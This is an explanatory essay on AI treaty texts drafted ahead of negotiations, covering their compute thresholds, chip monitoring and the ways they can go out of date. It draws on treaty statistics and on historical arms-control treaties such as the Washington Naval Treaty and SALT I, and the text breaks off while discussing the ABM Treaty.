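# How pre-drafted AI agreements go out of date, and how they can be built to adapt

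## What a pre-drafted AI agreement contains, and how it can go out of date

A pre-drafted AI agreement is a treaty text on artificial intelligence (AI) written before governments are ready to negotiate one, for use once they are. Researchers and campaign groups have published several since 2023. Most would limit how much computation a developer may use to build a new AI system, and most would have an international body check that states respect the limit. None is in force. Years may pass before a draft is used, and in that time the AI systems it covers, the leading states and companies, and the hardware they use may all change.

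People write such agreements early because they expect political will to arrive late and not to last. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) argues that there is almost no room for a binding agreement at present. The United States has no incentive to bind its AI industry by treaty when it can regulate at home, the paper argues, and China cannot accept rules that open confidential models to outsiders. Wilkinson and colleagues expect governments to move quickly only after a serious shock, such as a failure of the financial system or the loss of control over an AI system. For a short period after such a shock, called the crisis window, governments accept measures that they refused before. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 led to agreement on nuclear safety norms, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 produced the Basel III rules for banks. A crisis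 tends to bring some kind of governance even if nobody has prepared for it, and the result may then be bad. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore want "off-the-shelf" treaty frameworks ready beforehand. Their publisher, the British policy institute Chatham House, points out that governments already keep such drafts on file in arms control, trade and finance.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt the race towards superhuman AI, published a full treaty text in November 2025 for much the same reasons. MIRI's *Summary* of that text acknowledges that states lack the will to adopt it, but says that political will for a policy is often missing until it suddenly appears.

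### What the drafts count

Current AI models consist of a very large set of numbers, called parameters. During training, computers repeatedly adjust the parameters until the model does well on examples. Training usually begins with pre-training on a huge body of general data, followed by post-training, which adapts the model to particular tasks. Inference means running the finished model, for instance to answer a question. Training and inference both consist of arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part, and one such addition or multiplication is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model.

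The totals are so large that drafters write them as powers of ten. The number 10^24 is a one followed by 24 zeros, and 10^25 is ten times as much. According to an estimate that MIRI cites, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025, beginning with OpenAI's GPT-4.

The H100 is a chip that the American company Nvidia designs for AI work. It performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, provided by chips of any make. Drafters use this unit so that a rule about hardware doesn't have to list every product by name.

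Drafters want to limit dangerous ability, and they use training compute as a proxy because it is easy to measure. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that nobody knows what a model can do until someone has trained it, and by then it may be too late to contain. Developers can estimate training compute before they start, inspectors who monitor the chips can check it from outside, and it follows ability reasonably well. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, from the Institute for Law & AI, describes it as a trigger that identifies models that might be dangerous enough to need reporting and testing.

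Training compute becomes a less reliable proxy for a model's ability as researchers find better training methods and data, because developers can then reach the same ability with fewer operations. This is called algorithmic progress. MIRI uses a published estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold each year, and thinks that more recent data show a faster decline. A model can also perform better when its user uses more computation for inference, which training compute doesn't include.

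### The MIRI draft of November 2025

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is among the most detailed in circulation. It has fifteen articles, each with a commentary and a list of precedents. Its terms are severe because Scher and colleagues believe that superhuman AI, if anyone builds it with present methods, could well lead to human extinction.

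Under Article I, which states the purpose, no party may develop or deploy artificial superintelligence, and each must prevent anyone in its territory from doing so. Because nobody knows at what point further progress would produce such a system, the article also forbids activities that "materially advance" towards it. Article II defines superintelligence as any AI capable enough to plan and successfully carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not apply that test to a model that does not yet exist, so the draft relies heavily on numerical limits. It presumes that any development that breaks these limits without authorisation is an attempt to build superintelligence.

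Article IV bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must hand over the training code and data in advance, and on-site inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run in writing. The run may use only techniques on an approved list. Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train without approval. The international body can grant exceptions for work such as self-driving cars or medical technology.

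Scher and colleagues set the ban's training compute limit slightly below the level of strong models from the summer of 2025, such as the Chinese DeepSeek-V3 (3 × 10^24 FLOP), to leave a buffer against algorithmic progress. MIRI estimates that a training run at the limit would cost around a million dollars, which many companies could afford. It admits that the choice of limit is a gamble, because nobody knows how much training compute a superintelligence would take.

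The draft needed a separate rule for existing models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. Many of these are open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, so no treaty could recall them. The draft lets people keep using existing models but limits further training of them to 10^23 FLOP. Under this limit, any training of a model that predates the agreement counts as post-training.

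Rules about training are of little use unless the parties can check on one another, so the draft also regulates hardware. Article V obliges states to place every group of chips with a capacity above 16 H100-equivalents in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university laboratory. The chip limit is linked to the training limits. H100s work about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so sixteen of them that calculate in 8 bits and stand idle half the time perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. An undeclared cluster of about this size could therefore reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in a little over seven days, but would need about two years to reach the prohibited level of 10^24 FLOP.

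With such a low limit, inspectors have to find very small clusters. Scher and colleagues think that clusters of 10,000 chips are probably easy to locate, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect difficulty below 100. MIRI concedes that monitors probably cannot reliably track clusters of 16 chips. Other articles are meant to reduce this problem by having inspectors follow new AI chips from the factory to a declared site and verify there that the chips run existing models and do not train forbidden ones.

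Under a cap on computation alone, AI could still become more capable through better methods, so Article VIII also restricts research. It covers improvements that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as the design of more efficient AI chips and advances in making them. The international body would sort such work into controlled research, which could continue under monitoring, and prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research controversial and normally a bad idea, but defend this one with the example of the transformer, the model design behind current language systems. By one estimate, it cut the necessary computation 7.2-fold in a single step, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. They also acknowledge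 that the rule would be hard to enforce. Intelligence agencies would probably notice a large secret project, but they might not notice a few researchers pursuing a different kind of AI on ordinary computers.

An Executive Council of two members, the United States and China, would run the agreement and act only when both agree. Each can veto the decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, the staff that would organise inspections and, under the draft's procedure for technical changes, move the thresholds. An earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, shares most of the definitions but had a council of 15 that decided by majority vote, made up of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council and ten elected states. Scher and colleagues leave the final membership to negotiation, though they do not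 believe that any agreement could work without both the United States and China. States that build superintelligence, whether or not they are parties to the agreement, would face sanctions first and, as a last resort, cyber or military strikes on their facilities.

Scher and colleagues present this treaty as unfinished. They call their numbers best guesses and leave much of the detail to technical annexes that negotiators would have to write. The precise definition of an AI chip, for example, is still missing. They believe the text would have been technically sufficient if states had adopted it on publication, but warn that "advancements in AI capabilities or development methods would hurt its efficacy".

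### Two other drafts

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil published a shorter text, Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence, in 2023. It bans AI systems above a Moratorium Threshold of 10^24 FLOP. Developers of systems at or above a Danger Threshold of 10^21 FLOP must show that they follow safety rules. The text leaves the creation of an enforcement agency to later negotiations. The treaty would enter into force 60 days after any two states have ratified it.

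Both this ban and MIRI's set a limit of 10^24 FLOP, but the limits allow different amounts of computing. Computers can store a number in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and fewer bits mean less precision and faster arithmetic. Miotti and Wasil count 32-bit operations. Scher and colleagues count either 16-bit equivalents or the operations in whatever format the developer used, whichever is higher. If operations are converted in proportion to the number of bits, as in MIRI's formula for chip capacity, 10^24 operations in 32 bits equal 2 × 10^24 in 16 bits, so a run exactly at Miotti and Wasil's 2023 limit is at double MIRI's 2025 limit.

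The gap widens with 8-bit arithmetic, which MIRI assumes in its estimates for the H100. A run of 10^24 operations in 8 bits comes to 2.5 × 10^23 in 32-bit terms, a quarter of what Miotti and Wasil allow. Under MIRI's rule, all 10^24 would count. States would have to agree on a conversion rule before using the 2023 text, because it doesn't contain one.

The same article of the 2023 text also requires states to prohibit the possession and use of systems above the Moratorium Threshold, as well as their development. Dozens of such models now exist, and many are free to download, so a government that adopted the wording unchanged would have to outlaw software that people already have on their own machines. Scher and colleagues considered such a ban infeasible for their own draft.

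*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, March 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that also relies on a compute threshold but gives no figure. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that several governments have set up to test advanced models, would choose the threshold, decide how to calculate it and revise it. They could also add other measures to it. Above the threshold, the institutes or other public bodies would audit each model during training, with access to its inner workings. If they found an unacceptable risk, the states would have to make the developer pause. Companies that rent out computing capacity would report how much their customers use.

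| | Miotti and Wasil, 2023 | Scholefield and colleagues, March 2025 | Scher and colleagues, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development stops | Above 10^24 FLOP | When auditors find unacceptable risk | Above 10^24 FLOP; above 10^23 for further training of existing models |
| Oversight starts | At 10^21 FLOP | At a level that safety institutes choose | At 10^22 FLOP |
| Unit | 32-bit operations | Left to the institutes | 16-bit equivalents or actual operations, whichever is higher |
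| Research on better methods | Unrestricted | Unrestricted | Restricted |
| States it depends on | Any two that ratify | The United States and China at least | The United States and China as council |

An agreement that contains no number has the advantage that its number can't go out of date, but it relies more on auditors, whose methods are new. Scholefield and colleagues themselves report that the British institute does not regard its tests as able to certify a system as safe. But a fixed number suggests more precision than the field has. Among the proposals Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, all from 2023 or later, the threshold for special rules ranges from 10^21 FLOP (Miotti and Wasil) to 10^25 FLOP (the campaign group PauseAI), a ten-thousand-fold difference.

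### Four ways a draft can fail to fit

Rules about new technology often rely on proxies. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, uses the term "governance misspecification" for cases where careless drafting or an unforeseen development causes the proxy to stop working, making the rule useless or even harmful. The compute threshold in an AI treaty can fail this way. A draft can also go wrong in what it regulates, how it checks compliance and whom it binds. These four problems can occur together, but they need different repairs.

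A draft's scope is too narrow if a dangerous system falls outside the activities it regulates. MIRI's draft focuses on training. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if a model from before the agreement proved dangerous simply to run, perhaps because it could do AI research on its own, states would also have to control inference, with more invasive measures than the draft contains. In August 2025 they judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much, but that judgement could go out of date. Mistakes in scope are also awkward because Chatham House advises drafters to settle the scope and function of an off-the-shelf text in advance.

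A computation threshold can stay clear and enforceable but stop matching the level of danger. MIRI imagined its agreement taking effect one to two years after it chose the thresholds, and warned that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP then would be more capable, maybe much more, than one of the same size at the time of writing. If training efficiency tripled each year, a 10^24 FLOP run two years later would be equivalent to a 9 × 10^24 FLOP run originally. That is well above the roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP used for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, the models MIRI used as benchmarks. A threshold can also prove too low, banning useful systems with no gain in safety, if dangerous abilities turn out to need far more computation than the drafters feared.

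Verification, which is how parties check that others are keeping an agreement, can fail even when the scope and the number remain sound, because it depends on assumptions about how developers use hardware. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) reports that the institute had to tighten its definition of a monitored chip cluster five months after publication, because the original wording left a loophole for secret training on unregistered chips.

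Finally, a pre-drafted agreement can name the wrong members. Some of the states and institutions it relies on may lack the position that the drafters assumed, or may not exist. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty lets a network of national AI safety institutes decide whether to pause a model, and it cannot be effective without the United States and China. But Scholefield and colleagues note that China had no official national institute when they wrote, only five organisations that did similar work between them. China would have to found an institute or choose one of the five before the treaty could operate as written.

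## Theory and treaty statistics: why fixed terms age, and the case for drafting anyway

All four failures come from changes that happen after drafting ends, and a sceptic can turn this into a general argument against drafting early. The sceptic would say that AI changes faster than states make treaties, and a draft must fix details before anyone can use it, so details fixed years in advance will be wrong when the crisis window opens. On this view, early drafting is wasted effort, and it does harm if a government hurriedly adopts the outdated text.

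The claim about speed is correct, within limits. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, the estimate MIRI uses, it halves in under eight months. Treaties change more slowly. The Outer Space Treaty dates from January 1967, when few countries had ventured into space. The Harvard Gazette's *Updating Cold War-era Outer Space Treaty long overdue, but big hurdles loom* (2026) reports wide agreement that the treaty needs updating, but says political division between states stands in the way.

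Slowness of this kind would equally hurt a treaty that governments began to write right after a disaster. They would need time to negotiate it, and it would then go out of date like any other. Drafting early adds a period before the text is used, but the text is unusually easy to fix during that period. A draft binds nobody, so its drafters can change it without parliamentary ratification, as MIRI did with its definition of a monitored chip cluster.

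### Rules, standards and gaps

Whether a draft has to fix details depends on what kind of law its drafters want. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes laws by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide a rule's content before anyone acts, as with a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, while a judge decides a standard's content afterwards, for example by ruling on whether a driver went at a reasonable speed. Rules usually take more work to write, because lawmakers have to settle the hard questions in advance. Standards take more work to use, because each driver has to guess what a judge would decide and each judge has to work it out. People are also more likely to act as lawmakers intended if they can easily find out how a law applies to them, which favours rules.

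MIRI's draft includes both rules and standards. Its ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP is a rule, and its ban on activities that "materially advance" progress towards superintelligence is a standard. The standard should age better, since it can cover methods that nobody has invented yet. But its full meaning is settled only after someone has acted, and MIRI counts compute in the first place because it may be too late to contain a model once it is finished, so a treaty against that danger needs at least some rules.

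Kaplow also separates the choice between rules and standards from the choice of how detailed a law should be. When rules catch harmless cases and miss harmful ones, as critics complain, it is partly because the rules are simple, and a rule can be complicated. A compute limit that fell by a stated fraction each year would still be a rule, and it would go out of date more slowly than a single number as long as the forecast behind the fraction held.

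No treaty can state every party's duties in every possible future. Economists call an agreement that leaves such gaps an incomplete contract. Koremenos (2009) gives the usual reasons for these gaps in *The Continent of International Law*, a working paper on treaty design. The parties cannot think of every case, and deciding what to do in each would cost too much. Some cases are also too expensive to describe precisely enough for an outsider to check whether they have arisen.

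One would expect states that leave gaps in a treaty to appoint someone to fill them, and Koremenos tested this on 142 treaties. The first measure of completeness added up features such as length and precision, and it had almost no correlation (−0.027) with whether a treaty sent disputes to arbitrators or a court. The second used factor analysis, a statistical technique that extracts what several measurements have in common, and gave a correlation of −0.451, meaning that less complete treaties sent disputes to arbitrators or a court more often. Koremenos takes this as strong support for the idea, but the result depends so much on the measure that it deserves some caution. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty fits the pattern, since it leaves the compute threshold to safety institutes. A usable draft therefore needs either the details or a body with the authority to supply them, so the sceptic's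 claim that it must fix the details is too strong.

Open wording can age too. Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires "appropriate international consultations" before any activity that might harmfully interfere with someone else's. The clause contains no number, but it assumes that operators will have time to talk. According to an article in War on the Rocks, an American online magazine on security, that assumption is obsolete because automated systems now decide in a split second to move a satellite out of the way. The title of Rebecca Crootof's chapter on treaties and new technologies, *Jurisprudential space junk*, is a good image for such a clause, which stays in place like a dead satellite but no longer does its job.

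Law generally lags behind technology, and treaties lag further because an amendment normally binds only the states that accept it. MIRI's draft rests on the same kind of assumption as Article IX. It requires inspectors from two countries to approve certain training runs in writing beforehand, which assumes that training happens in separate runs whose start can be delayed. If developers came to train their models continuously, the procedure could not be applied, whatever numerical threshold the draft set.

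### The case for drafting now

Wilkinson and colleagues recommend "off-the-shelf" texts that could be used after a disaster, a scandal or a shift in opinion. Their model is an American-led draft on hydrofluorocarbons (a group of industrial gases) that was ready years before states agreed in 2016 on the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer.

They attach conditions to this. States must settle the core of the text, meaning its scope and function, while it is still a "zero draft", the early version from which negotiators work. By then they should agree on the main obligations, the technical and political wording, how to carry out the agreement and, in general terms, how to handle compliance. The text must also be easy to tailor after adoption, ideally through an amendment mechanism. It should consist of modules, so that governments can match the sector, actors and institutions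 to the crisis they face. Whoever carries out the agreement should be ready to use existing enforcement mechanisms, alone or with new ones.

Wilkinson and colleagues want this work done in calm periods because less is at stake then. Governments can agree on substance before signing anything, and sign before they have to pay for anything, so a state can show support without committing to much. Questions of enforcement, burden-sharing and limits on sovereignty can wait until states approve the text and bring it into force. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI without waiting for a new agreement between states. Governments could also agree on "red lines" in advance, so that a breach, such as the use of AI to design a biological weapon, would activate a protocol for reporting threats.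 Wilkinson and colleagues concede that whether any draft is used will still depend on political will at the time.

A fixed core and a modular design conflict in places. If the core limits the scope to training, no module can bring in inference, which is the gap that Scher and colleagues saw in their own draft. But if governments may choose the sector and the actors during the crisis, little of the scope is settled, and each open choice gives them more to bargain over when they have least time. The two fit together best if the core holds the duties and the decision-making procedure, and the modules hold the numbers, units and lists.

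It is harder to decide when states should settle enforcement. Wilkinson and colleagues propose that states agree on it in general terms at the start, after which they could postpone the difficult part. But that part includes outside access to confidential models, which is one of the causes of the present deadlock, and states would have to face it again during the crisis window.

Modules may also depend on one another, as MIRI's chip limit depends on its training limits. Suppose better training methods led states to lower the monitoring threshold tenfold, to 10^21 FLOP. An undeclared cluster of the permitted size would then reach the threshold in about 17 hours instead of a week, and states would have to reconsider the chip limit too.

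In a crisis, the alternative to an outdated draft is more likely to be a text that officials improvise in a few weeks than a well-informed treaty, so early drafting is not necessarily wasted effort. Officials can quickly replace wrong numbers in a draft if the definitions and institutions around them are sound. The objection that early drafting could do harm is stronger, since a hurried government might adopt Miotti and Wasil's 2023 ban on possession unchanged.

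The danger is greatest when nobody maintains the draft. Maintenance gets harder as a draft gains official support. A research institute can revise its own draft in an afternoon, but no state has agreed to that draft. Once governments have agreed on a core text, they have to agree again to change it.

### When a treaty in force no longer fits

States can also repair or leave an outdated treaty after adopting it, and the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 sets the general rules for doing so. Under Article 31, states must read a treaty in good faith, by the ordinary meaning of its words in their context and "in the light of its object and purpose". MIRI's draft states a broad purpose, so its parties could agree that "training" covers a new way of improving a model that the drafters had never encountered. *Treaty Stasis* (2014) describes how states fill such gaps when new capabilities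 appear. The treaty narrows the range of possible answers, and the parties may need further instruments, such as declarations or resolutions, to settle the rest. Interpretation is less useful for changing numbers, since the parties can't read 10^24 to mean 10^23.

Article 62 lets a state cite a fundamental change of circumstances as a ground for leaving a treaty only under narrow conditions. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the earlier circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations they still have to perform. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a study of how such agreements might end, Finke (2026) thinks one likely case is that a state outside the agreement gains a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members.

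Ordinary technical progress would probably not qualify under Article 62, because the drafters have predicted it in print. The International Court of Justice reasoned similarly in 1997, when Hungary tried to end a 1977 treaty on dams in the Danube. The court held that new environmental knowledge was not completely unforeseen, and that the treaty had clauses that let the parties take account of it. By that reasoning, a good updating clause in an AI agreement would make Article 62 even harder to invoke. A successful plea would still only release a state from the agreement or suspend it, and the outdated number would continue to bind the members who stayed.

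Most treaties have their own clauses on leaving. For those that don't, Helfer (2012), in *Terminating Treaties*, counts thirteen articles of the Vienna Convention that supply rules on ending a treaty or withdrawing from it. Article 54 lets a treaty end at any time if all the parties consent. Article 56 presumes that a state cannot withdraw from a treaty without an exit clause, unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Leaving out an exit clause therefore comes close to prohibiting withdrawal. Helfer (2019), in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*, knows of no international instrument that expressly forbids withdrawal, though several important ones have no provision for it.

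### What treaty statistics show about flexibility

The best figures on how states prepare for change come from Koremenos's sample of treaties. United Nations members must register their treaties, and Koremenos sampled randomly from each of the lists for economics, environment, human rights and security, leaving out texts that did not qualify, such as those that only carry out another treaty. At least two trained coders answered more than 500 questions about each treaty, and on average they disagreed on about 4% of the quantitative ones. The working paper covers up to 145 treaties, and the sample later grew to 234. Uncertainty about future conditions was the most common problem the treaties addressed, in 66% of cases overall and 68% of those on security.

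States often respond by limiting the treaty's term. *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2016), the book that grew out of the project, finds that the typical treaty has a finite duration. More than 80% of economic agreements have an end date, as do just over half of environmental ones. The average treaty also has a withdrawal clause but no escape clause, which would let a member temporarily suspend a duty without leaving. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) shows that states choose fixed terms more often when they face greater uncertainty. The parties to the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, for example, could negotiate new quotas when the term ran out, and they changed them in 1968, 1976 and 1983.

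An AI agreement with an end date would therefore be quite ordinary. Finke recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation works out the conditions for loosening the limits, together with a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. Finke also describes drawbacks of a known end date. Developers who expect no renewal could use the time to prepare for a burst of activity, and anyone who wants to influence the decision on renewal would know when to apply pressure.

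The length of notice before withdrawal is a harder choice. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement obtaining enough chips for a training run at the limit and starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest such data centre so far took about four months to build, so Finke proposes four months' notice, which would let members leave in time to stay ahead. Koremenos and Nau (2010) analysed 86 agreements in *Exit, No Exit*. Four months falls at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in those agreements, so roughly seven in ten require longer notice.

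Koremenos also finds, as Helfer reports, that notice periods tend to be longer where members could gain by cheating, and members could clearly gain by cheating on limits to AI development. Koremenos sees such details as safeguards against states using a flexible clause to upset the cooperation they agreed to. Past practice thus favours a long notice period for an AI agreement, but the speed of construction favours a short one. Finke notes that the proposal assumes members cannot reliably predict or prevent growth in an outsider's computing capacity. Good monitoring of chips abroad would give members earlier warning and make a longer notice period safer.

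The statistics offer little evidence about fast-moving technology. Koremenos's sample has no heading for technology, and most of the uncertainties in it concerned slower change. In 1973 France and Mauritius protected investments without knowing whether Mauritius's sugar-dependent economy would stay stable. In 1974 Denmark and Sweden agreed to protect the strait between them without knowing how much pollution it could take. The coders also worked from the texts alone, so the data show which clauses states wrote, but not whether states used them or whether the treaties kept up with events. The sample contains only treaties that states concluded, so it excludes drafts that went out of date before anyone adopted them.

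## Past treaties overtaken by new technology or new powers

The history of individual treaties shows how clauses fare once circumstances change. In five well-known cases, a new technology or a change among the powers made the text outdated.

| Treaty | What it limited | What overtook it | Time after signature | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hague gas declaration, 1899 | Projectiles made solely to spread gas | Release of chlorine from cylinders, 1915 | Nearly 16 years | Scope |
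| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers | A race to build heavy cruisers, obvious by 1927 | About 5 years | Scope and proxy |
| SALT I Interim Agreement, 1972 | Launchers for long-range missiles | Missiles with several warheads, in service since 1970 | None | Proxy |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Defences against long-range missiles | Plans for defences in space, 1983 | Nearly 11 years | Scope, later membership |
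| Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, 1990 | Heavy weapons of two groups of states | End of the Warsaw Pact, 1991 | Under 8 months | Membership |

### Gas shells and gas cylinders

At the Hague peace conference of 1899, governments promised not to use projectiles "the sole object of which" was to spread suffocating or harmful gases. The text, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reproduces as *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, is less than a page long and defines none of its terms. Its scope depended on a means of delivery, the projectile, and on the word "sole". When Britain joined in August 1907, its envoy left "sole" out of the promise in a note published by the British foreign ministry (FCDO, 1907).

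On 22 April 1915, the German army opened 5,730 cylinders of chlorine along six kilometres of front near Ypres in Belgium, and the wind carried the gas to the enemy trenches. The troops fired no projectiles. After the war, German lawyers also argued that a shell that scattered fragments as well as gas did not have gas as its sole object.

The gap in the wording is only part of the explanation. Vec (2017), in *Challenging the Laws of War by Technology, Blazing Nationalism and Militarism*, points out that the same conference had also adopted a general ban on poison and on weapons that cause superfluous injury. This ban was closer to what Kaplow calls a standard, and it covered much more. Before 1915 most jurists took the ban on poison to mean wells, food and water pipes, though the French professor Frantz Despagnet had already discussed poisoned air. Once gas had been used, German authors argued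 that it was not poison and caused no unnecessary suffering. They also claimed that France had used gas first and that Germany had merely retaliated. Vec notes that this last defence assumes the rule was valid, since a reprisal is a response to another party's breach.

Better wording alone probably would not have prevented the attack. A 1902 German General Staff manual had taught officers that military necessity permits any means that achieve the aim of the war. Other governments hardly protested on legal grounds. The ICRC made no formal appeal until February 1918, and by then the Allies were also using gas and calling it a reprisal. The declaration was also weak because it ceased to bind anyone once a state outside it joined the war, as the United States did in April 1917.

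States closed the gap in 1925 with the Geneva Protocol, which bans the use in war of poisonous and all other gases, along with "all analogous liquids, materials or devices", whatever the means of delivery.

An old clause can also restrain people after new technology has narrowed its scope. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 banned explosive or inflammable projectiles lighter than 400 grammes. In 1914, incendiary bullets proved very effective against the balloons from which observers directed artillery. According to *Is arms control over emerging technologies just a peacetime luxury?* (2019), an article on the ICRC's blog, German pilots received written orders to use such bullets only against balloons, and British and French pilots asked for similar papers because they feared execution if captured with the ammunition.

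### Cruisers just below the battleship line

After the First World War, the main naval powers tried to prevent a shipbuilding race. The *Treaty Between the United States of America, the British Empire, France, Italy, and Japan* (1922), usually called the Washington Naval Treaty, capped each country's total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and similar large warships). The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons of replacement ships, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Aircraft carriers had separate tonnage caps. Other warships were limited to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns each, but the treaty did not limit how many a navy could build.

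Navies soon treated the limit on each ship as a design target. American Foreign Relations' *Arms Control and Disarmament* describes admirals rushing to build cruisers that fell just below the 10,000-ton line. Shortly before the 1927 Geneva naval conference, *Time* magazine counted 14 of the new cruisers with 8-inch guns for Britain, four for Japan, three for France, and two each for Italy and the United States, including ships still under construction. They cost about $10 million each.

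The negotiators had seen this gap and looked for a formula for smaller warships, but they did not find one. An attempt to abolish or restrict submarines also failed. It was also unclear whether battleships were the right thing to count. *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936* (Hall, 1982) describes how German submarines had brought the Allies close to defeat while Britain's battle fleet could do nothing against them. A British committee then took evidence for two months on the future of the battleship without settling the matter. Less than a year later, the British government signed a treaty that used battleships as the main measure of naval strength.

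Some of the treaty's provisions were more farsighted. It classed all carriers that existed or were under construction in November 1921 as experimental, so a navy could replace them at any age within its total tonnage. Article XXI also required the parties to meet eight years after the treaty took effect, to consider changes in response to technical and scientific developments. They returned to negotiations before then, at a conference in Geneva that failed in 1927 and another in London that set totals for cruisers in 1930. EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty* gives figures that add up to 323,500 tons for the United States, 339,000 for Britain and 208,850 for Japan. France and Italy did not accept these totals, but all five powers agreed to postpone replacing battleships until after 1936.

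Three of the five powers thus managed to close the technical gap on cruisers after eight years, but dividing tonnage between countries was a harder problem. Japan resented its smaller share and gave notice in December 1934. Under Article XXIII, notice from a single member ended the treaty for everyone, no earlier than 31 December 1936, and it ended on that day. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the Washington Post saw "no cause for excitement" when Japanese delegates walked out of the last conference in January 1936. Hall concludes that the system was open to failure because it left out some relevant countries and some relevant technology. Even so, the treaty limited battleships for more than thirteen years, and Finke counts it as a relative success.

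### Launchers and warheads

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union concluded the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), which produced an Interim Agreement that froze the number of launchers for long-range nuclear missiles. A launcher is the underground silo or submarine tube that holds a missile until it is fired. Article I barred both sides from starting to build more fixed land-based launchers after 1 July 1972, and a protocol capped submarine launchers at 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union. The agreement did not limit warheads.

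Like training compute, launchers were a proxy that outsiders could measure, in this case for nuclear striking power. Article V left each side to verify compliance through its own "national technical means", mostly satellites. A satellite can photograph a silo but can't show how many warheads the missile inside carries.

The proxy had begun to fail before the agreement was signed. In 1970 the US Air Force deployed the Minuteman III missile, whose three warheads could each strike a separate target, an arrangement called MIRV (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles). In 1971 the US Navy deployed Poseidon, a submarine missile that typically carried about ten warheads. Article IV allowed both sides to modernise and replace their missiles, so the United States could add warheads without adding launchers. The 550 silos that eventually held Minuteman III contained 1,650 warheads instead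 of 550, and 31 submarines with 16 Poseidon tubes each could carry nearly 5,000. The Soviet Union tested its own MIRVs in 1973 and soon put them on missiles much larger than the American ones.

Both governments had expected this. In 1970 the United States had proposed a ban on MIRVs with on-site inspections, which the Soviet Union rejected. The Soviet Union proposed banning the production of MIRVs but not flight tests. The United States, which had already finished its main tests, saw this as a way for the Soviet Union to catch up. Both sides then signed an agreement that did not limit MIRVs.

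The Interim Agreement ran for five years, and both sides then said they would keep observing it. SALT II, signed in 1979, improved the proxy by setting a separate, lower limit on launchers for any type of missile that had been tested with several warheads. The US Senate never voted on SALT II, because President Carter asked it to delay after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 limited the warheads themselves, allowing each side 6,000 under agreed counting rules, and let inspectors examine missiles on site.

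It took 19 years to move from limiting launchers to limiting warheads, partly because this required inspections that one side had rejected in 1970. Drafters of AI agreements face a similar choice. A measure closer to dangerous ability than training compute would require outsiders to test the models, and Wilkinson and colleagues say China cannot now accept that kind of access.

### Missile defence by other physical principles

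The two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty on the same day as the Interim Agreement. The treaty banned each side from defending its whole country against long-range missiles, on the theory that neither would strike first if it could not stop the other's retaliation. Each side could defend two small sites with up to 100 interceptor missiles at each, and a 1974 protocol reduced the limit to one site.

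The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty's negotiators had considered inventions that did not exist yet. Article II defined an ABM system by its function, as a system to counter long-range missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptors, their launchers and radars. Article V banned developing, testing or deploying systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land platforms. Under Agreed Statement D, if systems "based on other physical principles", such as lasers, were created, specific limits on them would be "subject to discussion" in the treaty's standing commission and to agreement by amendment.

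In March 1983 President Reagan announced the research programme that became the Strategic Defense Initiative, which included plans for defensive weapons in space. In October 1985 the administration put forward a new reading of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, argued that Article II covered only the components it listed, so the ban in Article V didn't cover lasers. He reasoned that Statement D would have been unnecessary if the treaty already regulated such devices, and that it restricted only their deployment. On this reading, the United States could develop and test them in space.

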